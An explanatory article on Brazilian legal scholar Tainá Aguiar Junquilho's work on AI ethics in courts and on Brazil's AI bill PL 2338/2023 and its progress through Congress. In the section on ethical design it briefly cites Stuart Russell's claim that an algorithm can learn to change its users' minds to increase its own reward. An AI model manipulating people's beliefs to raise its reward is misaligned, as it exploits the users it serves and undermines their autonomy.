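# Tainá Aguiar Junquilho on the regulation and ethics of artificial intelligence in Brazil

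## Who is Tainá Aguiar Junquilho, and what is Brazil's AI bill?

Tainá Aguiar Junquilho is a Brazilian lawyer and legal scholar who works on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. She teaches law, innovation and technology at the Instituto Brasileiro de Ensino, Desenvolvimento e Pesquisa (IDP), a teaching and research institute in Brasília. In her doctoral thesis and a book, she asks what ethical limits should apply when lawyers and courts use AI. Much of her public work since 2023 concerns what Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or "bill"), should require and how it should fit with the country's other laws.

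The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. It went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, and was still there in November 2026. Brazil has no general AI law yet, and most of Junquilho's proposals on regulation concern a bill that Congress can still change.

### Career and affiliations

Junquilho earned a master's degree in law at the Federal University of Espírito Santo (UFES) and a doctorate at the University of Brasília (UnB), where Cláudia Rosane Roesler and Ana Cláudia Farranha supervised her. Her doctoral thesis, *Aplicação de inteligência artificial ao direito* (Junquilho, 2022), combines a reading of the academic literature with a comparison of official guidelines and interviews with specialists. The thesis cites an earlier article on the risks of AI in law, which she published with Maia Filho in 2018.

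She also had some contact with the development of AI for courts. In her thesis acknowledgements, she thanks her "colleagues" on Projeto Victor, an AI project of Brazil's Supreme Court, and writes that they taught her a great deal. She evidently worked alongside the team, but she does not state her role, and the acknowledgement is not evidence that she designed or ran the system. She also thanks colleagues at Neoway, a Brazilian data company, again without stating her role.

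Her affiliations are clearer from 31 October 2023, when she listed them while testifying at a hearing of the Senado Federal, the upper house of Congress. The chair introduced her as a professor at IDP. She said she was a practising lawyer, researched AI regulation at IDP, and sat on the national digital law commission of the OAB, the Brazilian bar association. She added that she belonged to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for digital rights, and that she would hand over its note on the bill after speaking.

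The last of these affiliations matters for reading her testimony, because Junquilho spoke both as an academic and as a member of a group that had already publicly supported regulating AI. In *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that AI systems would perpetuate structural discrimination unless their makers built in transparency and diversity from the design stage. It presented regulation as a way to achieve both responsible use and innovation.

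The best source for Junquilho's current posts is a set of slides on PL 4/2025, a separate Senate bill that would reform the Civil Code. In them she describes herself as a professor at IDP, a lawyer and a consultant at SentelIA. The slides are undated but can't be older than 2025, so she probably held the same posts in 2026. She doesn't mention the bar commission or the coalition in them, but her credit is only a few lines on a closing slide, so the omission doesn't show that she had left either. In the references she lists a 2024 report that she co-edited at IDP's Laboratory for AI Governance and Regulation, on how Brazil's regional electoral courts had ruled on deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) in that year's elections.

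### How the Senate made the bill

The Senate asked a commission of jurists to help prepare a new text on AI, and the commission drafted the bill in 2022. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. As introduced, it contained nothing about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound. Junquilho reminded the senators at the 2023 hearing that generative AI had reached the public about a week before the commission delivered its report.

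A temporary committee on AI, known by its Portuguese initials CTIA, then took over the bill. Its rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and proposes changes to it, was Senator Eduardo Gomes. According to the bill's official history, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), Gomes read out a revised version on 4 July 2024. Five days later the committee put off its decision, after Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone the discussion and the vote. In September the committee held another hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, where the speakers included representatives of a technology industry council in Washington and Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. Gomes presented further revisions on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December, and the committee approved the last of them the same day.

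By then senators had filed almost 200 amendments. Gomes accepted 27 in full and more than fifty in part, and incorporated them into a substitute, a complete replacement for the original text. The Senate therefore voted on a revised version of the jurists' draft, and criticisms of the 2023 version, including Junquilho's, don't necessarily apply to the 2024 version.

The full Senate approved the substitute on 10 December 2024. Senators had proposed 45 more amendments for that stage. Of these, 14 were withdrawn by their author, and the Senate followed Gomes in rejecting the other 31. The official history names four senators who voted against the bill (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) but gives no overall count. In the same decision, the Senate shelved seven related bills from 2019 to 2024, including PL 21/2020, an earlier AI bill from the Chamber.

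### Risk tiers

PL 2338/2023 uses risk-based regulation, in which the duties attached to an AI system grow with the harm its use could do. A single set of duties for all AI would be either too strict for a translation app or too lenient for a system that helps decide who enters university.

The news outlet Brasil de Fato described how the tiers work in its report on the Senate vote. Each system is first assessed for how it could affect human life and fundamental rights. The bill bans systems whose risk it treats as excessive, such as autonomous weapons. High-risk systems remain legal but carry extra duties, above all an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a study of the harm that the system could do to people's rights. This tier includes AI that selects candidates in a university entrance exam, self-driving vehicles, and some uses in health, education and policing. All other systems have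 to comply only with the general rules on data protection and fundamental rights. A translation tool would probably belong in this last group, but that example is Brasil de Fato's, since the bill does not list low-risk uses.

A system's risk tier depends on how it is used, not on the technology. Brasil de Fato gives the example of face recognition, which is low-risk when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when the authorities use it for mass surveillance in public places. The same article also lists real-time face recognition in public spaces among the banned uses, with exceptions for specific situations. Presumably the high-risk duties apply to the uses that those exceptions allow, but the article does not explain how the two statements can both be true.

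The bill provides for repeated reassessment, so a system that starts in a tier with light duties can later move to one with heavier duties. Classification is therefore a continuing task for companies. Much also depends on who checks the classification and how often, which the list of tiers doesn't determine.

### The five parts of the bill

In her slides Junquilho divides the bill into five parts: principles, rights, risk classification, governance measures, and supervision and liability.

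The principles are general aims that apply to all AI. In her slides, she quotes one from article 3, which says people with disabilities must be able to use AI systems safely and independently, with full accessibility. The rights belong to people affected by AI systems. She singles out the right to an explanation of automated decisions as one of the bill's pillars. For example, someone denied a loan by an automated system could ask for the reasons.

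Risk classification sorts AI systems into tiers. Article 13 contains the bans, and the slides quote its passage on systems that induce people to behave in ways that damage their own or other people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Once organisations know their system's tier, they have to take governance measures, such as impact assessments and human supervision. Junquilho calls human supervision an essential requirement for high-risk systems and sensitive decisions.

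The fifth part covers who enforces the rules and who is responsible for harm. For enforcement, the bill would create a National System for the Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence, made up of state bodies, self-regulation entities and experts. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), which already oversees data protection in Brazil, would supervise the system.

Copyright is not one of the five headings, but it brought famous artists to the Senate to follow the vote, including the singers Marina Sena and Paula Fernandes and the actor Paulo Betti, Brasil de Fato reported. The Senate's text allows the use of protected works for research, journalism and education if the source is legitimate and the use is non-commercial and does not harm the authors' rights. It also requires consent before anyone uses a person's image or voice in AI, and would make developers pay rights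 holders. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) was still discussing the payment duty two years later.

Some rules on automated systems already apply without the bill. Article 20 of the general data protection law (LGPD) gives people the right to request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions about their credit or professional profile. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, sets their rules on AI. Neither set of rules is a general AI law, because Article 20 covers only fully automated decisions based on personal data and the CNJ's rules apply only to the courts.

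### The bill in the Chamber, 2025 and 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. Under article 65 of the Constitution, the Chamber reviews the bill as the second house, and if it amends the text, the bill goes back to the Senate.

In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for the bill with 33 full members, 33 substitutes and one more seat that rotates among the smaller parties. Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), which set up the committee, gives the bill's new title. Pacheco's version covered only "the use" of artificial intelligence, while the Senate's final text covers its development, promotion, and ethical and responsible use, "based on the centrality of the human person".

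Luísa Canziani chaired the committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro became its rapporteur. Their plan, set out in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), was to hold hearings and seminars, then draft a report, and finally debate and vote in the committee.

The first stage went more or less to schedule. The committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025, which Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) analysed for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. The first session dealt only with the work plan. Among the outside speakers at the others, 33.1 per cent came from the private sector, 27.7 per cent from government, 21.6 per cent from civil society and 15 per cent from the technical and scientific community. The mix varied a great deal between sessions. On 12 August, when the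 subject was national competitiveness, two thirds of the speakers came from the private sector and the rest from government.

The hearings also reopened questions that the Senate had already answered. Rodrigues and colleagues list several on which the speakers had not agreed, including how to define AI, how to grade its risks, and whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and Anatel, the telecommunications agency. Speakers also disagreed on whether the law should regulate foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers build many products on) or only the finished systems. On copyright, they disagreed on whether developers should pay when they train a model on protected works or only when they use it commercially. If the deputies settle even a few of these questions differently from the Senate, the final law could differ considerably from the 2024 text.

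Regional seminars followed in late 2025. *Informação Técnica*, a summary written for the committee by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, covers a seminar held in Fortaleza on 24 November.

The second stage took much longer. In early June 2026 Motta still hoped that the committee would vote by the 9th and that the bill would then go to the full Chamber, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On the 9th he ruled out a vote that week. O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still drafting his report and that Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first. The condition makes sense given article 65, because a text the Senate has already accepted is less likely to be delayed when it returns there.

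By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as facing a regulatory vacuum, except that the Superior Electoral Court was imposing its own strict requirements for the 2026 elections.

On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, by then with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The presidential runoff followed on 25 October. On 5 November Caldero still described the text as a bill before the Chamber, and there is no sign that the deputies had voted on it by early December. They have finished voting on a separate bill about competition in digital markets, as Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência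 de mercados digitais* reports, but that vote did not advance PL 2338/2023.

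## What ethical limits does she set for AI in law and in the courts?

In her thesis, Junquilho arrives at six ethical principles for AI in law: transparency, responsibility, equity, accountability, explainability and sustainability. Their Portuguese initials spell TREPES. She regards the six as the existing ethical minimum but thinks they achieve little without binding, risk-based law. Her more specific limits concern the courts, where she wants people to review AI output, litigants to be able to challenge it, and criminal cases to have stricter rules.

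Junquilho published the research as a 208-page book, *Inteligência Artificial no Direito* (2022), in the same year. Its table of contents is almost the same as the thesis's, but the book ends with GU.IA-Jus, a practical guide to applying AI in justice systems. The guide starts on page 201, so it is at most eight pages long. Its brevity fits a remark in the thesis that any procedure for making AI ethical must be realistic and easy to carry out, or it will lose its effect.

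### How she arrived at TREPES

Junquilho wanted to find what the literature, the guidelines and her interviewees had in common. She began with three searches in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, covering 2017 to 2021. A search for "ethics" and "artificial intelligence" found 661 articles, of which she could download 503. A search for "artificial intelligence", "decision making" and "law" found 121, of which she downloaded 73. Replacing "decision making" with "principle" gave 85, of which she downloaded 61. She then used Orange, a data-mining program, to find their most frequent words. Medicine and health came up most in the general search. In the two legal searches, criminal law was prominent, along with words for problems such as bias, privacy and black boxes. "Transparency" recurred in all three searches.

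She then compared the European ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which a Council of Europe commission adopted in 2018, with Resolution 332, the guidelines for AI in courts that the CNJ modeled on the charter in 2020. She found five principles in both: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control.

She interviewed three technologists, four judges and four social scientists for about an hour each. The judges included the presidents of the Supreme Court and the Superior Court of Justice, both of which were already running AI projects. She reports difficulty finding women and Black researchers to interview, especially in technology.

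She took the six principles from the articles when she combined the results. She argues that the guidelines also contain these principles but lack a certification scheme or a supervisory body. The interviewees raised much the same ethical concerns and did not know how to put the principles into practice.

Counting words shows what researchers discuss, but not what they recommend or whether they are right. An article attacking transparency as a goal would add to the count for "transparency" just as much as one defending it. The list of six also depended on Junquilho's judgement. She left out "governance", although it was among the frequent words in the first and third searches, but included "sustainability", which is missing from the five principles she found in both guidelines. Responsibility and accountability also overlap so much that she elsewhere uses both Portuguese terms to translate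 the English word "accountability".

On a more practical level, her interviewees in all three groups agreed that there were plenty of principles but no effective rules with penalties. One of them, a law professor at IDP and member of the ANPD, had compared several ethics documents and found that they shared a vocabulary, but she could not derive any concrete indicators from their concepts.

Junquilho accepts this criticism. She set out to find an ethical minimum for AI in law, and acknowledges that the one she found is common to every field. It applies to a hospital as much as to a court, and a judge can't learn from it how much explanation to give a litigant. She therefore adds that every project should document what its system does, assess its impact, manage data so that no group is over- or under-represented, and undergo continuous audits and security tests. She also suggests an ethics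 board for each project. These practical measures are easier to check than the six principles, though she does not specify what result would make a system fail an audit.

### Ethical design as a fundamental right

Junquilho bases her case for ethical design on the claim that AI is not neutral. Although numbers and code look impartial, people select the data, write the algorithms, hire the team, decide what to fund, and judge whether the results are good enough. People control these choices even when nobody can follow the inner workings of a neural network. She concludes that ethical duties fall on the people who make and use AI.

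She also warns that AI can harm democracy, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that an algorithm can learn to change its users' minds to increase its own reward. AI puts privacy at risk because developers train models on large amounts of personal data, and it puts equality at risk because a model trained on past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them. Since these harms affect such basic rights, she argues that people should have a fundamental right to ethically designed AI.

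This is a good argument for regulating design, but a weaker one for creating a separate right. Brazilian law already protects privacy and equality, and a person harmed by a biased system could rely on those protections. A right to ethical design would add the most protection before any harm occurs, when nobody yet has a complaint about discrimination or privacy. Junquilho doesn't say in the thesis who could enforce the right at that point, or against whom.

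For the content of ethical design, she adopts three senses of the term from Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI:

- **Ethics in design** is about the development process. Teams anticipate the consequences of their choices, involve the people affected and verify the result.
- **Ethics by design** is about how the system behaves. It includes constraints on that behaviour and, in Dignum's version, ethical reasoning built into the algorithms.
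- **Ethics for designers** covers the codes of conduct, standards and certification that apply to the people who build and use AI.

A court that commissioned software to sort appeals would therefore consult judges and lawyers during development, limit what the software could do with an appeal, and hold its developers to a code of conduct. Ethics by design fits less easily with Junquilho's view that AI has no ethics of its own. When she restates the idea, she writes about integrity in the use of data and understanding the models, but leaves out machines that reason about ethics.

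### Projeto Victor and the other court systems

Brazilian courts began using AI before they had rules for it. The best-known system is Projeto Victor, which the Supreme Court developed with the University of Brasília. The court takes an extraordinary appeal only if the issue matters beyond the parties, a test called general repercussion. Victor separates out the five main documents in each case file. It also identifies appeals that fall under one of the 27 most common general-repercussion themes, so that the court can return them to the lower courts. An error could send an appeal back under the wrong theme, even though Victor does not decide who is right. In 2023 the court introduced a successor that groups cases with similar texts.

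Junquilho compiled a table of AI systems for courts, mostly from a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian research institution. The survey counted 64 projects, in use or under development, in 47 courts. Most of the projects did clerical work, but some came closer to judging, as these examples from her table show.

| Court | System | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Superior Court of Justice | Athos | Groups similar documents and finds cases that raise the same legal question |
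| Court of Justice of Pernambuco | Elis | Sorts tax-enforcement cases, which made up more than half of the cases pending in the state |
| Court of Justice of Roraima | Mandamus | Analyses decisions, drafts the resulting court orders and distributes them by urgency and location |
| Court of Justice of Paraná | Larry | Suggests judgments in mass claims |
| Regional Labour Court of the 1st Region | A set of predictive models | Estimates whether conciliation will succeed and whether a higher court will change a ruling |

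The count dates from 2021, before chatbots became widespread, so it is not a reliable measure of how many courts use AI today. Junquilho also had trouble finding information about the projects, which she took as evidence that the courts were not transparent enough about them.

She still expects large gains from AI. When she wrote, Brazilian judges would have needed more than two years to clear their backlog even if nobody had filed a new case. Software that sorts documents and identifies repeated claims could free judges for harder work. Better searches for past rulings could also make the courts more consistent, as the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure requires. The judges she interviewed shared these hopes, but one technologist was more sceptical and asked whether AI was really necessary everywhere. Junquilho accepts this concern and warns against innovation for its own sake and against expecting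 technology alone to fix a slow legal culture.

Consistency also carries a risk. Software may put an unusual case into a standard group, and a litigant who doesn't know why will find it hard to argue that the case is different. Junquilho borrows the term "technological decisionism" for this risk.

Court files also contain very private facts. One judge recalled a benefits claimant with HIV who didn't want her to ask about it at the hearing, because the witnesses would find out. Developers could remove such data before training, but one technologist warned that this could remove data about children, for example, and leave them worse off. Junquilho calls the situation "judicial Dadaism", after the art movement that embraced chaos, and admits that the interviews left more doubts than certainties.

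### Opacity and the duty to give reasons

Brazilian judges must give reasons for their decisions so that the losing party can understand and contest them. Deep learning makes this difficult because people can see a model's inputs and outputs but often can't tell how it got from one to the other. The interviewees described two trade-offs: the most accurate models are usually the hardest to explain, and companies may protect their trade secrets by refusing to disclose how their products work.

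Junquilho's main example is COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that due process entitled him to know how the software calculated his score. The state's Supreme Court held that a judge could use the score in sentencing even though neither the court nor the defendant knew the method, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

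Resolution 332 required a "satisfactory" explanation for any decision that an AI system proposed, but didn't define "satisfactory". The interviewees thought publishing the source code would not be enough, since most people couldn't understand it. Junquilho would rather require an explanation of a system's risks than of how it reached a particular result, because explaining the risks is more achievable.

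That is a low standard for a court, because a litigant could know a system's error rate and still not know why she lost. The standard is defensible only if a judge also gives independent reasons for the decision, so Junquilho's position on explanation depends heavily on human review.

She also wants procedural law to provide appeals when a court has used AI. She asks whether article 20 of the LGPD already gives people a right to have such decisions reviewed. Article 20 probably doesn't help much, because a judgment that a judge has considered and signed is not fully automated.

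### Prediction and criminal law

Lawyers can use past rulings to predict how a court will decide, how long a case will take and how much it might be worth. Junquilho sees benefits in this, because parties who know their chances can settle earlier. She also notes that prediction requires many similar cases, so it works badly for unusual ones.

Her main ethical concern is that only rich litigants may be able to afford AI that predicts court decisions. A company that can predict which cases it will lose could settle them and let the others go to judgment, and so influence which precedents the courts create. She cites labour cases in which courts refused to approve settlements between Uber and its drivers, and alleged "fraud by means of algorithms". In one of them, the parties had requested approval less than 24 hours before judgment. France responded to prediction with criminal penalties for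 some statistical analysis of judicial decisions. Junquilho instead wants wider access to the data and tools, so that both sides can use them.

She wants stricter limits in criminal law, because it can deprive people of their liberty. Resolution 332 said that the use of AI in criminal matters "should not be encouraged", especially for prediction. She asks whether this means that it is permitted but not publicized. The resolution also made exceptions for calculating sentences, checking whether a defendant is a repeat offender, and sorting files. It barred models that check for repeat offending from suggesting a conclusion worse for the defendant than the judge would have reached without them. A judge could be sure of this only by deciding before seeing the model's output. Junquilho calls for more precise limits but does not propose banning AI from criminal cases altogether. She opposes facial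 recognition in policing, because she thinks it would reinforce discrimination and the imprisonment of particular groups.

### Can AI cure bias?

Most of Junquilho's interviewees agreed that AI could reveal bias in past decisions. One technologist called bias in AI "ready-made lemonade", meaning that a model trained on those decisions exposes old prejudices and people can then train a better one.

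Junquilho accepts that AI can expose prejudice but denies that it can eliminate it. She cites a study in which the Brazilian Jurimetrics Association, which applies statistics to law, compared the criminal chambers of São Paulo's Court of Justice. The study found that the result of an appeal varied widely depending on which chamber heard it. Publishing the figures did not make the chambers more alike. She argues that this would require people to want to change, and that the causes of prejudice in Brazil go back to slavery, colonisation and dictatorship.

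The study supports her point about the need for action, but it is weaker evidence of discrimination. Chambers can differ because some judges are stricter, even if none treats one group of defendants worse. Junquilho also cites more direct evidence, ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, which compared defendants by race and found higher risk scores for Black defendants.

Removing race from the data would not solve the problem either. As the ANPD member explained, a model can learn the same pattern from other information that correlates with race. Junquilho recommends representative data, diverse teams and constant audits as a first step, but does not expect them to be enough.

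### Human review and the CNJ's current rules

All the interviewees agreed that AI must not decide cases without human supervision in any area of law. One judge explained that the way a witness gives evidence can completely change her impression of the facts, and she doubted that a machine could handle this kind of intuition.

Intuition is a risky basis for the argument, though, because elsewhere in the thesis Junquilho draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain that quick, intuitive thinking is a source of bias. Her other arguments for human review are stronger, because a judge can hear objections, give reasons and answer for the result. The unanimity is also weaker evidence than it might seem, since she chose only 11 people and four of them were judges.

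Her thesis also predates current AI. She described general AI, which could do anything a person can, as still distant and left it out of her study. Her most advanced example of a language model was GPT-3, from 2020. By late 2026, a single model can draft legal arguments, write large programs, prove new mathematical theorems and work for long periods without help. Whether or not such systems count as general AI, courts can no longer assume that an AI tool does one narrow job.

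The CNJ has changed its rules for this reason. In the text it voted on in February 2025, the CNJ (2025) explained that it had written Resolution 332 for the tools available in 2020 and needed to extend the rules to generative AI. It issued the new rules in March as *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025).

The new rules are closer to what Junquilho wanted. In 2022 she called on the CNJ to set risk levels for AI in the courts and create ways to enforce them. The CNJ now classifies uses by risk, and Itabira Online, a regional news site, reported that a new 15-member committee can revise the classification. It includes representatives of the bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders. Judges may use chatbots if they follow the risk criteria, and the committee can assess whether commercial tools are suitable. The European Union had already proposed risk tiers for AI in 2021, so the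 similarity doesn't show that Junquilho influenced the CNJ.

The CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) classifies most profiling of people's behaviour as high-risk, along with assessing and weighing evidence in contested cases, including witness testimony. High-risk uses are still legal, so a court may use AI to help with the task that the interviewed judge thought required human intuition. Much then depends on what supervision involves in practice, because a judge who approved an AI assessment of a witness without having watched the testimony would have supervised the system only formally.

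## How does she want AI to be regulated?

Junquilho wants Congress to pass a binding general law on AI, with duties that depend on risk, and to set up a central authority that works with the regulators of each sector. She argued for the law in her thesis. In October 2023 she testified to the Senate AI committee (CTIA), where she argued for the authority and asked for specific changes to the AI bill, PL 2338/2023. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 largely has the structure she wanted, but the Chamber could still change it.

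### From principles to binding law

Junquilho begins her case for a binding law by arguing that ethical principles are weak on their own. Some people she interviewed for her thesis were uneasy about building AI for the courts at all, because no law settled who would be responsible if it failed.

She recommends what the legal scholar Juliano Maranhão calls "regulated self-regulation". The state would first pass a general law with binding minimum standards. This law would assign responsibilities, create one or more oversight bodies, set criteria for impact reports, require records of what AI systems do, and promote public education about AI. Each sector's regulator would then decide how risky particular uses are and add its own rules. The CNJ would do this for the courts.

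The name is a little misleading, since the minimum standards would be compulsory. Junquilho cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote in 2021 that law should replace self-regulation in the AI industry, and she thinks the same holds for Brazil's public bodies. But she warns that excessive limits could cause another AI "winter", the researchers' term for a period when progress stalls.

PL 2338/2023 differs from this model by setting the risk tiers in the general law rather than leaving them to each sector. This gives companies in every sector the same starting point, and Junquilho did not object to it at the hearing.

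In her thesis, Junquilho quotes an interviewee who complained that debates about regulation involve companies and the state but not the people AI affects most. She offers no remedy there, but her later design for a regulator partly addresses the complaint.

### Who should supervise AI?

The hearing on 31 October 2023 was about elections, journalism and democracy. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), Junquilho began with the state's use of AI. She said that 44 of the country's 92 courts were using or developing it, and that the social security institute used it in deciding who received benefits. She had also read that schools in Paraná were using it to analyse emotions. She argued that people in a democracy have to be able to understand why the state has granted or refused them something.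 For example, someone who loses a benefit should be able to find out what part the software played.

Junquilho argued that an AI law without a supervisory agency was bound to fail, because nobody would know who was supposed to inspect and audit the systems. She was replying to speakers at earlier hearings who had opposed a dedicated AI agency, arguing that AI is used everywhere and that supervising it takes knowledge of each sector. She suggested two designs. One was a central body with a seat for every sectoral agency and members from several disciplines and parts of society, inspired by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which already brings different sectors together. The other was a central regulator that coordinates the existing sectoral ones.

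She didn't choose between them, or say whether the central body could overrule the agencies or would only coordinate their work. For instance, she didn't say who would prevail if the health regulator approved a diagnostic system that the central body considered too dangerous.

Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, spoke next. She considered PL 2338/2023 the best AI bill before Congress but not ready to become law. The bill was only six months old, whereas Brazil had debated its internet law for five years and the European Union had begun work on AI in 2018. She wanted the sectoral agencies to lead because AI is opaque and hard to inspect, and she saw no other way to enforce the rules.

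Kaufman and Junquilho disagreed more about timing than about institutions. Kaufman did not rule out a central agency for coordination, and she proposed a council of sectoral regulators and university research institutes that might eventually become one. This council would be much like the body Junquilho wanted, with a seat for every agency. But Kaufman wanted the council to work out a framework before Congress passed anything, while Junquilho thought the state had to respond in time for the 2024 elections.

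João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policies, thought the bill's format suited the challenge, but he wanted more specific laws to prevail where they overlapped with it. Electoral law would govern campaigns, a separate bill (PL 2630/2020) would govern social networks, and the general AI law would cover the rest. He also saw no great urgency.

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved rules on AI in campaigns in February 2024, while Congress still hasn't finished the general law. This supports Brant on elections, because a specialised body dealt first with the danger that Junquilho considered most urgent. Brant's approach helps less with uses of AI that no existing agency supervises, where a central regulator would matter most.

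### Innovation and the constitutional amendment

Junquilho also told the senators that the choice some earlier speakers had presented between innovation and regulation was a false dilemma. She argued that a law can include measures that support responsible AI, and that innovation itself needs legal certainty.

This rebuts the claim that any regulation blocks innovation, but it doesn't show that a particular bill won't. Kaufman raised this narrower objection, fearing rules so complex that only large companies could cope with them, which would concentrate the market, or so general that they protected nobody. Junquilho wanted incentives for startups, which might offset some of the burden, but she didn't estimate what compliance would cost a small company.

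Her general point has since become widely accepted. Rodrigues and colleagues concluded from the Chamber's hearings in 2025 that regulation and innovation reinforce each other, because clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and encourage investment. The speakers agreed on this principle but still disagreed about which rules to adopt.

Junquilho also recommended a constitutional amendment, which she had proposed in her book, to make the production of responsible AI a fundamental right. An amendment would protect the right from a later Congress that wanted to weaken the AI law. It would also be much harder to pass than an ordinary law, since it needs three fifths of the votes in each house, in two rounds. She offered no wording at the hearing, and a judge could hardly apply such a right without a definition of "responsible".

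### Her requests and the Senate's text

Junquilho asked the committee for several changes to the bill:

- definitions of developer, supplier and deployer
- incentives for Brazilian startups, in addition to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision
- investment in education and digital literacy
- labels that identify AI-generated content
- support for research and companies working on generative AI in Portuguese

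The definitions matter because one company may build a model, another may sell it and a third may use it to screen job applicants. A law can't easily give each a suitable duty unless it distinguishes between them. The request about Portuguese had more to do with industrial policy. Junquilho thought Brazil's size, language and diverse population gave it an advantage in building its own generative AI.

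At least three of these ideas match later versions of the bill. The 2023 text contained nothing on generative AI, but *Construindo Consensos* (Caballero, Ammon and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2024 Senate draft that defined it as a model intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or code.

Junquilho and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who had been rapporteur of the commission of jurists, quote article 24 of a draft in their chapter for Rosa and Araujo's *Direito e Novas Tecnologias* (2024). Under that article, the government would have to work with companies, researchers and civil society to develop the capacity to identify and label synthetic content. The article does not by itself oblige a company to label every image its software produces.

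The closest match is the central coordinating regulator that Junquilho had described to the senators. In his preface to Bioni, Alves and colleagues' *Inteligência Artificial Desafios Regulatórios* (2026), Senator Rodrigo Pacheco writes that the sectoral agencies would be part of the national system coordinated by the ANPD. This doesn't show that she caused the change, since the committee heard 83 speakers at 14 hearings and others also wanted a coordinating body.

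The committee agreed less on her main subject, AI and democracy. Brasil de Fato reported a dispute over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages to get the bill through the committee, under a deal between the government and the opposition.

Congresso em Foco (2025) reported in May 2025 that the deputies were then preparing to take the bill in a new direction. Luísa Canziani, who chairs the Chamber's committee, promised a more technical and varied debate that would include developers and business. The committee's hearings also reopened the question of who should supervise AI, and the deputies could still reject the Senate's arrangement. At the 6 August session on governance, 57.1 per cent of the speakers came from government, and Rodrigues and colleagues counted none from universities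 or the technical community.

Junquilho also relied on two foreign models. The day before the hearing, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring US agencies to report on AI risks, and she presented it as support for a central authority. Kaufman drew nearly the opposite lesson, seeing the order as typical of a government that relied on existing laws and structures. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act is the stronger precedent for Junquilho's position. It was still under negotiation when she spoke. The EU adopted it in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

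### How strong was her evidence on elections?

Junquilho told the senators that AI was threatening the integrity of democracy. She said that an MIT study had found Cambridge Analytica's algorithms 70 per cent effective at influencing behaviour and votes. Cambridge Analytica was the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over the use of Facebook data in the 2016 US election.

The study she named does not support this. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues used survey experiments on US policy issues to test their own method of matching political advertisements to people. They did not evaluate Cambridge Analytica. In one experiment, their targeted messages outperformed the alternative strategies by an average of 70 per cent or more. That advantage is relative, so if an untargeted message changed very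 few minds, a targeted one could still change only a few more. The advantage also appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested, and using more than one personal characteristic to choose the message brought no further gain.

Kaufman rejected the Cambridge Analytica example altogether in her closing remarks. She recommended *Network Propaganda*, a 2018 book by Yochai Benkler and others, which she said had found practically no influence on the 2016 result from the company or other AI tools. She still thought people could use AI to confuse voters in future, and wanted the electoral court to prepare. Evidence from 2016 is a poor guide to current AI, which can argue with each voter individually and produce realistic video.

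Junquilho's examples of generative AI were more relevant. Candidates in South Korea had campaigned with AI avatars, and someone had made a deepfake of a British candidate for prime minister. These cases show that people were already using the technology in politics, but not that it changed any votes. She also said that filter bubbles, in which algorithms show people what they already like, had contributed to the attacks on the US Capitol in January 2021 and on government buildings in Brasília two years later. She cited the writer Eli Pariser for the concept, but no research linking filter bubbles to either attack.

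### Deepfakes in Brazil's electoral courts

*Construindo Consensos*, the IDP study that Junquilho co-edited and co-wrote, provides better evidence from Brazil. The TSE's 2024 rules prohibit deepfakes in electoral advertising, restrict chatbots and avatars, and require campaigns to label AI content. To find out how the regional electoral courts were applying these rules, Caballero and colleagues searched the TSE's website and Jusbrasil, a legal database, for rulings issued after the rules took effect that contained the word "deepfake" in its various spellings. By 19 September 2024 they had found 57 rulings, and they could analyse all but one, which was sealed.

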